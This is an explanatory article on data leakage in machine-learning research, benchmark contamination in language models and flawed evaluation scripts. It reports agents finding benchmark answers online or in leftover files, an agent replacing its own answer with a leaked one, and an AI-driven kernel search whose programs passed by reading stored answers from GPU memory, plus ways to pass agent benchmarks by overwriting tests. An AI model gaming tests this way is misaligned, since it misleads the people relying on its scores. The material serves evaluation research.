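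For 20 of those reviews, the site lists both how many papers the reviewers examined and how many had errors. In total, 560 of the 1,014 papers examined (55%) had errors. The share ranges from 15% in a neuroimaging review to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging and family relations. The 55% figure is not a reliable estimate for science as a whole. The list omits reviews that found no errors, which raises the figure, and papers whose leaks the reviewers missed count as clean, which lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Some of the papers with errors may still have reached true conclusions.

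Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the errors into eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers report a model's accuracy on the same patients it learned from. |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps in patients' records with averages that include the test patients. |
| Joint feature selection | They pick the 25 genes that best separate the sick from the healthy in the whole dataset, and only then split it. |
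| Duplicates | The same photograph is in the training set and the test set. |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. |
| Temporal leakage | A model learns from data for 2015 and then "forecasts" 2010. |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets. |
| Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest. |

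Kapoor and Narayanan use the word "leakage" broadly. In the blood-pressure and autism examples, no information about the test cases reaches the model during training. They include these examples because, as with other leakage, the score is too high for the scientific claim it supports. Some types are also easier for a reviewer to spot than others. A short program can find exact duplicates, but whether a drug is a fair clue to a diagnosis depends on when doctors prescribe it, and the code doesn't contain that information.

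### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked one field themselves, civil war prediction. Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts about a country, such as its income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. For decades they used logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the results. From 2016, several papers reported far better predictions from more complex models, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

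Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers from 2016 to May 2021 and found 124 candidates. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and split their data into training and test sets, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of all 12 and found serious errors in four. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and all four had appeared in leading journals.

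The first was by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), who measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The random forest scored 0.94.

The paper did not mention that more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing. For 70 of the 90 variables, there were no values at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the known ones. They ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcomes, so its estimate of a test country's agricultural exports, for example, could depend on whether war had broken out there. Kapoor and Narayanan show in their supplement that the estimates for peaceful cases bunched together in a narrow range. A random forest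 can learn such a range, but logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls with a variable, so the leak favoured the more complex random forest.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) had the same leak because they used a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released with the missing values filled in. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) had a different leak because their predictors included variables that recorded civil war itself, such as another research group's count of the wars in progress.

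| Paper | Complex model, published | Best logistic regression, published | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy, not AUC) | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The advantage almost disappeared. In the last case, a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before scores 0.975, slightly better than either model.

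According to Princeton University's project site, nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. Running the code was not enough either. When Kapoor and Narayanan ran the first paper's code unchanged, the random forest scored 0.95, which seemed to confirm the published result. The score fell to 0.64 only after they understood and replaced the gap-filling step. Two published critiques of the paper had already missed the error, and it remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply. One of the critiques, Wang's paper, had the same leak. About five years passed before Kapoor and Narayanan released their corrected analysis in 2021.

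### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumours

A more prominent case is Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, published in *Nature* on 11 March 2020. They searched for traces of microbes in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours, and trained models to recognise each type of cancer by its microbes. Most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate. The result raised hopes of a blood test for cancer, and The New York Times (2023) reported that a company one of the researchers had co-founded secured $17.5 million to develop one.

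*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports two separate errors, found by going back to the raw data. The list of microbes had given the first sign of a problem. The model for adrenal tumours relied most on a virus that infects shrimp, and a bacterium that grows on seaweed seemed to be associated with bladder cancer.

The first was a mistake in counting. The original analysis had left millions of fragments of human DNA in the data and matched many of them to bacteria, partly because some bacterial genomes in public databases are contaminated with human DNA. For *Streptococcus*, the original analysis reported an average of 560,000 fragments in the bladder samples, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

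The second error, the leak, occurred during normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between the laboratories that had sequenced the samples. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no shrimp virus, including all 79 from adrenal cancer. After normalisation, 71 of those 79 had a value of 3.078874655 for the virus, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A model could therefore identify most adrenal tumours from a value that normalisation had introduced.

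Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 kinds of microbe for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts contained no information about cancer type. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and ran the original team's code. The typical model then detected 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the published ones.

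The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, February 2024). They pointed out that the normalisation program had never received the cancer types. They also trained models separately on the data from each sequencing centre and found that raw and normalised counts worked equally well. When they repeated the work with newer methods for removing human DNA, they still found a distinct set of microbes for each cancer.

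The first point may be true, but a leak is still possible. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, note that the cancers were unevenly spread over the sequencing centres, and that ten types came from a single centre. A program that adjusts each centre's data differently can therefore introduce differences between cancer types without using the cancer labels. The centre alone couldn't separate the ten types that shared it, so other variables in the correction probably contributed. The comparison with raw counts is weak evidence because those counts contained the misidentified human DNA. It also does not explain how models could sort samples whose raw counts were all zero.

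*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors, after expert reviewers confirmed that the evidence no longer supported some of the conclusions. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Rob Knight, who led the study, accepted the retraction but maintained that the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. The critics later searched 5,734 samples using stricter methods and found few links between microbes and cancer, as ecancer reported in *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. They still found some well-established links, such as the one between human papillomavirus and cervical cancer.

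Gihawi and colleagues made the leak public in a preprint on 31 July 2023, about three years and five months after the paper appeared. The retraction took another eleven months. More than a dozen other studies had used the faulty data by then. One of them, a 2022 paper on predicting survival and drug response, was not retracted until September 2025, when Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) reported in their *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce their results. By comparison, Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof three days after the proof came out.

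Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone qualified looked at the data. Steven Salzberg, the senior critic, told Retraction Watch that his group saw huge mistakes almost as soon as it had downloaded the data. The data were public, and the list of microbes was strange enough to make the critics suspicious. It included a shrimp virus, which nobody would have noticed if the model's features had been unnamed columns of numbers. Leaks without such a clue may last longer or never be found, so a typical leak probably lasts longer than the known cases suggest.

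### Checklists and programs that search code

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that researchers publish a model info sheet with each paper. The researchers would answer 21 questions on the sheet, such as how they kept training and test data apart at each step and why every feature is legitimate. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a broader checklist of 32 questions that covers a machine-learning study from its goals to its reporting.

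Kapoor and Narayanan tried the info sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every leak. This is weak evidence, because they already knew where the leaks were. A researcher who doesn't realise that it is a mistake to fill in missing values in the training and test data together may report in good faith that the two sets were separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that wrong answers could give reviewers false assurance, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

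*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that checks Python code for some kinds of leakage without running it. The program follows each dataset through the script and separates operations that treat rows one at a time, such as replacing a missing value with a fixed number, from those that combine rows, such as taking an average. If a step combines test rows with training rows and its result is used in training, the program reports a leak. It also looks for test rows in the training data and for test sets that a script uses repeatedly.

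In one example, a script generates 200 cases with 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels. It then selects the 25 features that best match the labels before splitting the data. Because these two steps are in the wrong order, the reported accuracy is 76%, while the true accuracy is about 50%.

Yang and colleagues' program was right in 92.9% of its checks, and it found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. The 30% figure includes mistakes in method whether or not they badly distorted the scores, and Yang and colleagues note that joint preprocessing often makes very little difference. The program does not look for illegitimate features or dependent samples, because both depend on what the data mean. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds the same analysis to a popular code editor and suggests repairs, but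 its developers did not measure its accuracy separately.

Language models can in principle judge what code means, but in one recent test a small model missed most cases of two kinds of leakage. For *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), the model answered 66 prepared questions about each file of scientific code. On notebooks that people had labelled for the earlier study, it found every case of joint preprocessing, though only 65% of its warnings were correct. It found 18% of the cases where a script used the test set repeatedly, and none where test rows went straight into training.

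Samsonau also ran the tool on code from 38 published papers and had a stronger AI model judge the warnings. That model confirmed only five of the 21 warnings in the most serious category, which includes leakage. The tool had been right 97.7% of the time on the short examples used to develop it, so its accuracy on those examples was a poor predictor of its accuracy on real code. Samsonau chose the smallest model that could do the tool's job, and a larger one might do better.

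Even a perfect search of a paper's code would have missed some of the leaks described here, because they were in data the researchers had downloaded. Colaresi and Mahmood could have published an inflated score even with flawless code, as could the studies that reused the normalised cancer data. Lean's `#print axioms` lists the assumptions a proof inherits, but a downloaded table of numbers usually has no record of the steps that produced it.

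## Measurements of benchmark contamination

A team that downloads a pretrained language model is in a similar position to the scientists who reused the faulty cancer data. Most developers don't publish the data they train their models on. If that data included benchmark answers, the team's scores can be too high even when its own code has no errors.

Benchmark answers can reach a model through its training corpus or through a search it makes during the test. The search is easier to trace because it is recorded in the trajectory, which a reviewer can read if it was saved, while training leaves only small changes spread over billions of parameters. But unlike training, a search can contaminate a benchmark that is newer than the model.

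### Why deleting copies is not enough

Developers usually try to keep benchmarks out of the training corpus by deleting text that matches them word for word, such as any text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. This misses paraphrases and derived datasets, from which a model can still learn the same solution.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with a public corpus. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest for the texts closest in meaning to each question, then used a language model to judge which of these set the same task. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the harder contest problems in CodeForces.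 No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

On pairs that people had also labelled, the judge recognised at least 96% of the equivalent tasks and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other, so the true share of duplicates is probably higher. The MBPP figure is partly due to how ordinary the exercises are. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions.

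Exact copies also get through filtering. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. Olmo 3's developers had filtered the data and reported ZebraLogic scores. They have since corrected the error.

### Contaminating models on purpose

To measure how much contamination raises a benchmark score, researchers train pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data includes the test questions. Finding a test question in a corpus doesn't show the size of this effect.

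In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how contamination affects scores on questions where the model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. They trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally add.

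The gain came entirely from memorisation, since every model's score fell back to about zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. These models were too small to solve competition problems without memorising them, so the experiment can't show how memorisation and real skill combine in a large model.

Reciting a solution from memory gets harder with length, because one wrong word can derail the rest. If a model's average surprise at the $t$-th token of a solution is $E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$, which fitted most of the models, its chance of reciting all $T$ tokens is roughly

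$$P(T)\approx\exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(E+A\,t^{-\alpha}\right)\right).$$

When $E$ is clearly above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially with length. When $E$ is near zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, in effect divides $\alpha$. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for the most contaminated models and about 2 for models with ten copies or fewer, so a steep drop is a sign of recitation.

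Commercial models go through much more training after any exposure to test questions. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied how this later training changes the effect of contamination. They trained four existing models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell until they almost matched those of the clean models.

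Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' ordinary training questions, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and a program rewards the right ones. The gap reopened with both methods, exceeding 2 points in all but one case and reaching 4 at most. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the benchmarks they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also led, by less, on similar benchmarks they had not seen, so part of that gain was real improvement.

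These gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on the difference between two models that each get half of them right is nearly 4 points. That margin excludes variation between training runs, which the experiment did not measure. The fact that the gaps go the same way in nearly every model is stronger evidence than any single gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect. In their models with more than ten copies, supervised fine-tuning made the test solutions harder to predict, apparently because the models forgot some of what they had memorised. The two experiments used very different amounts of contamination and different measures, so both results can be right. Together, they make it hard to know in advance whether later training will hide earlier contamination or reveal it.

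Paraphrases can have a larger effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that included rewritten versions of half the 250 questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Each question's rewrites appeared at the same rate as the MBPP duplicates. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than uncontaminated models on the other half of the questions, which did not appear in the training data in any form.

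The amount of contamination was realistic for each question but high overall, because MuSR made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also came from the clean model getting worse. Even so, the usual remedy of removing every question a model has seen would not have restored an accurate score, because the models had learned how to do MuSR puzzles in general.

### Answers found during the test

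In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on three well-known benchmarks. They marked a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. This happened for about 3% of the questions. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

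The agents often did better on those questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes this figure without saying that it applies only to the affected questions. If the 15% means percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark is about half a point.

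That half point is probably too low an estimate of all search-time contamination, because the check covered only one site. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages older than the benchmark, scores fell on two of the three benchmarks, most visibly for the agent that searches most. The excluded pages may have included both leaked answers and legitimate sources. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3% is weak evidence about them.

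CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, uses "solution contamination" for any case where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation. In late 2025, the centre reported using a language model to search transcripts of its past agent runs and having people confirm the cases it flagged. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 found a challenge's solution online in three of its attempts, and its predecessor o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed.

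Blocking the internet doesn't remove every such answer. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file left where they could read it. Claude Opus 4 had also read a project's later changes in the history stored with the code, but not the fix it was supposed to write. Successful cases were rare, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed some.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

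Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug report from one of 12 public Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works. OpenAI had experienced engineers choose the 500 tasks in 2024, and most leading developers came to report scores on them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to stop too, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

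To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to write out the fix, including the line numbers. The hidden tests for another task required a parameter name that the bug report didn't mention. GPT-5.2 passed, and its recorded reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release.

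The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% of them (82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. Further gains may therefore come mainly from memorizing the hidden requirements.

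OpenAI published examples of contamination but did not estimate how much it had raised the scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to an estimate in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what the programs do. The success rates of four recent models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest single effect. The same disguise left success rates unchanged on tasks created after the models' release, so it did not simply make the tasks harder.

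Part of that drop may be a loss of legitimate knowledge. A programmer who has used a library for years also works faster when its functions have their usual names. The newer tasks may also come from less famous projects, so the models had less familiarity to lose. The 6 to 14 points therefore measure how much the models rely on knowing the projects, which includes more than remembering solutions. Chen and colleagues also had experts question the models. For each model, they found signs of memory for more than 65% of the tasks, and memory of the actual repair or tests for more than 18%.

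OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its models had shown fewer signs of memorisation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company later withdrew that advice because an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened both benchmarks for problems Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to have memorised and left those out of the model's headline scores. Such a screen can miss memorised problems or exclude others by mistake.

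### Detection without the training corpus

Outsiders who can't search a model's training corpus have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. *Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text better if they have seen it, but they also predict easy text well. A common refinement scores only the least predictable words, and another compares how well the model predicts the text with how well it predicts slightly altered versions.

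The Poisoned Chalice competition in 2026 tested methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a given file of computer code. The organisers gave entrants two sets of files, one that the target models had trained on and one that they had not (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*). They first removed every file that a simple program could sort correctly by its vocabulary, because earlier detectors had often succeeded by relying on differences in topic or date.

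The entries were scored by AUC, the measure used for most of the civil-war models. The winner, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that the entrants had never had access to. All the other methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Katzy and colleagues do not give recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, because researchers in the field don't agree on which rate is acceptable. Recall can be roughly estimated from AUC by assuming that the scores of seen and unseen files follow bell curves of equal width. With false alarms on 5% of the unseen files, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a recall of about 10%. The best method's AUC of 0.773 corresponds to about 28%, which means it would miss roughly seven in ten of the files that a model had seen.

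Testing a whole benchmark is easier, because weak evidence from many questions adds up. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) measure how confidently a model predicts each question, first alone and then after seeing another question from the same dataset. The added example usually raises confidence if the dataset is unfamiliar, but often lowers it if the dataset is memorised, apparently because it disrupts recall. The contamination score is the share of questions for which confidence falls.

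This method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, while three older methods scored 76% to 90%. But the comparison was easier than the one in the competition, because the unseen datasets were newer than the models and often of a different kind from the seen ones, and nobody had removed the obvious cases. A high score also doesn't prove that a model saw the benchmark itself, since training on similar material raises the score too.

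The number of questions sets a limit on what any test of this kind can find. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share that a detector will find 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $e$ is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a detector as good as the competition's winner could detect contamination only if it affected about a tenth of the questions, and one with an AUC of 0.59 only if it affected about a third. A finding of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the test was too weak to detect it.

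Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the tester has a matched set of questions that the model has certainly not seen, which is hard to get for a commercial model. The formula was also unreliable in all nine controlled cases in which Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, because it breaks down for small samples. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that existing detectors gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases (60%) when tested on real benchmarks and models that had gone through several stages of training.

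*Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines several detectors to filter a benchmark. It keeps the share of contaminated questions among those it passes as clean below a limit that the user sets. Scores on the remaining questions may still be inflated, since scores on unseen questions also rose in the MuSR experiment.

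### Gains that come from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that contamination can mislead research comparing two training methods, even when both start from the same base model and so have the same advantage. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematical performance of Qwen2.5, a family of language models developed in China, even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model.

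Wu and colleagues first tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized problems in MATH-500, a widely used subset of the MATH benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero.

This test can also give false alarms. Given 80% of the text, the same Qwen model completed 5 of the 30 problems from a 2025 competition held after its release, presumably because so little was left to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines such errors. False alarms can't explain a completion rate of 54.6% when 40% of the problem is missing.

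Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen with different rewards. Random rewards noticeably raised its score on MATH-500, while Llama gained little or got worse. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Before this training, Qwen did badly with the standard chat format and much better without it, so part of its apparent gain on MATH-500 came from learning to cope with the format.

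The experiment doesn't show how much of the rest was memory. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than novelty, and random rewards might bring out a real skill that helps with competition problems but not with arithmetic. In either case, the practical danger is that a researcher who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 would conclude that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning.

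An automated researcher can easily make this mistake. Suppose an agent tries fifty training methods on one downloaded model, ranks them by their scores on a public benchmark and reports the best. Its code has no bugs, and it never adds test questions to the training data. But if the base model was already trained on the benchmark, the methods may differ mainly in how much memorized benchmark material they recover, as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did for Kocyigit and Yildirim. Rerunning the code would only reproduce the gain, as it would with a lucky seed. To find the error, a reviewer would have to repeat the comparison on new questions or, as Wu and colleagues recommend, on models from other families.

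## Audits of evaluation scripts and metrics

New questions can expose contamination, but they don't help if the script that marks the answers is wrong. For a multiple-choice test, the script only has to compare letters. Agent benchmarks are harder to mark because the script may have to check whether a repaired program, a changed database or a page of text is correct.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to assess ten widely used agent benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. In seven of the ten, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, such as ones that allowed shortcuts or were impossible to complete.

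### Full marks for doing nothing

In τ-bench, an agent works as a customer-service clerk, and the script compares the company's final database with the correct one. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should not change. An agent that sends an empty reply every time therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

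| Benchmark | Fault | Possible error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The script passes an agent that does nothing. | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files. | 100% without solving a task |
| WebArena | The script ignores irrelevant extra text, and a language-model judge accepts some empty replies. | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The script counts a command in a log as a successful attack. | 32.5 points too high |
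| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The script looks for parts of web pages that have since changed. | 28 points too low |

The first two figures show what an agent could get by exploiting the fault, and an agent that tries to do the work may gain much less. SWE-Lancer's developers put the tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone can list and replace the files in such an archive without the password, so an agent could replace every test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1.

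CVE-Bench, a test of agents' hacking skills, had faults that let agents pass without a successful attack. In one kind of attack, the hacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The script only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. Another fault let agents directly reach a server that was supposed to be off limits. Zhu and colleagues noticed this fault because agents passed that part in every trial run, and fixing it cut the success rate by 10 points.

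### Tests that reject correct answers

SciCode is a set of research problems from physics, mathematics and other sciences. Each problem has several steps. For each step, a model writes a function, and a script compares its output with a stored answer. By mid-2026 the best models' scores had levelled off at about 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored exactly the same as its predecessor on the public leaderboard.

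In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 test problems by redoing the science. They found 263 defects, 192 of which could make the script reject a correct solution. They dropped one problem because it had no unique answer. The 192 defects affected 58 of the remaining 64.

The most common defect was an unstated convention. In one problem, a model had to factorise a matrix, and the last operation could validly flip a sign or leave it unchanged. The instructions didn't specify which, but the script accepted only one. In another, the stored answer contradicted the instructions on whether a filter includes its boundary. Some tests required agreement to one part in $10^{15}$, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding could make a correct program fail. According to Hu and colleagues, 78% of the 192 defects take specialist knowledge of physics or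 mathematics to recognise.

They repaired the problems and tested twelve recent models on both versions. The models passed 45 to 60% of the steps in the original version and 84 to 98% in the repaired one. Their scores on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%, and Seed 2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, fell from first to sixth on that measure. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

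Some of the gain could come from easier questions, because adding a missing convention to the instructions also gives the model information. But without the convention, those questions had no single right answer. Hu and colleagues traced the results of four models step by step, and every newly passed step matched a documented correction. The same team did the audit and its reviews, and nobody outside the team has repeated it blind.

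A wrong stored answer resembles the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero, because no honest solution can pass. When every model fails the same step, the error looks like a limit of the models. The error can also affect other research. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used SciCode's tests to label 81 pieces of code as defective and 150 as correct, to measure how well language models find defects. Dong acknowledges that some of the 81 may be correct code that the benchmark rejects.

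Only eight of SciCode's defects made a test too lenient. Other audits can miss lenient tests because of how they select tasks. OpenAI examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, which is a good way to find overly strict tests but not ones that wrong solutions pass. SWE-bench Verified also had lenient tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that incomplete tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position.

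### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that uses language models to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most machine learning. Programmers call such a piece of code a CUDA kernel, after NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.

The system starts from an operation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and uses language models to generate GPU programs that do the same thing. A script compares each program's output with PyTorch's and times both. The system then shows the models some of the correct programs, sorted by speed, and prompts them for better ones.

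Sakana claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, but *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch.

Some of the programs, written for tasks from the public benchmark KernelBench, had not done the required computation. According to Zhu and colleagues, the benchmark's evaluation script left the correct answers in the GPU's memory, where a program could find them by reading past the end of its own data. A program that returned those answers would pass the correctness check and could finish very quickly, so a search for fast programs would tend to keep it.

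The search could do this without any model intending to cheat. NIST argues that a test score is misleading if the solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, regardless of the model's intent or understanding. Loopholes also disadvantage models that do the task as intended.

Twitter user @main_horse tested some of the published programs and found the problem. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that by 24 February Sakana had admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the evaluation script more robust and promised a revised paper. Clark (2025) reported the exploit the same day in the newsletter *Import AI 401*.

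Sakana had already discarded some early results because programs were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. It therefore knew that the search could produce programs that exploit flaws in the evaluation, but it still missed later cases. Outsiders probably caught them within four days because Sakana had published more than 17,000 programs that it described as verified, and because a hundredfold speedup is suspicious. A false 1.3x speedup might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

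Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed, which made up more than 40% of the total.

Two of their examples show that a program can produce correct output and still get a meaningless speedup, which a stricter check of the output would not catch. One task multiplies a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. The PyTorch version did a full matrix multiplication, including the zeros, so a program that scaled the rows was 51 times faster. Another task ends by applying softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, to a list with a single entry.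 The result is always 1, so a program that skipped the preceding calculation was 124 times faster.

If both programs are part of the average, they contribute $(124+51)/200 \approx 0.9$ to the 3.13. Averaging ratios exaggerates gains even without such outliers. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the average speedup is 1.25. The geometric mean, which Leech and colleagues suggest for scores of this kind, is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$.

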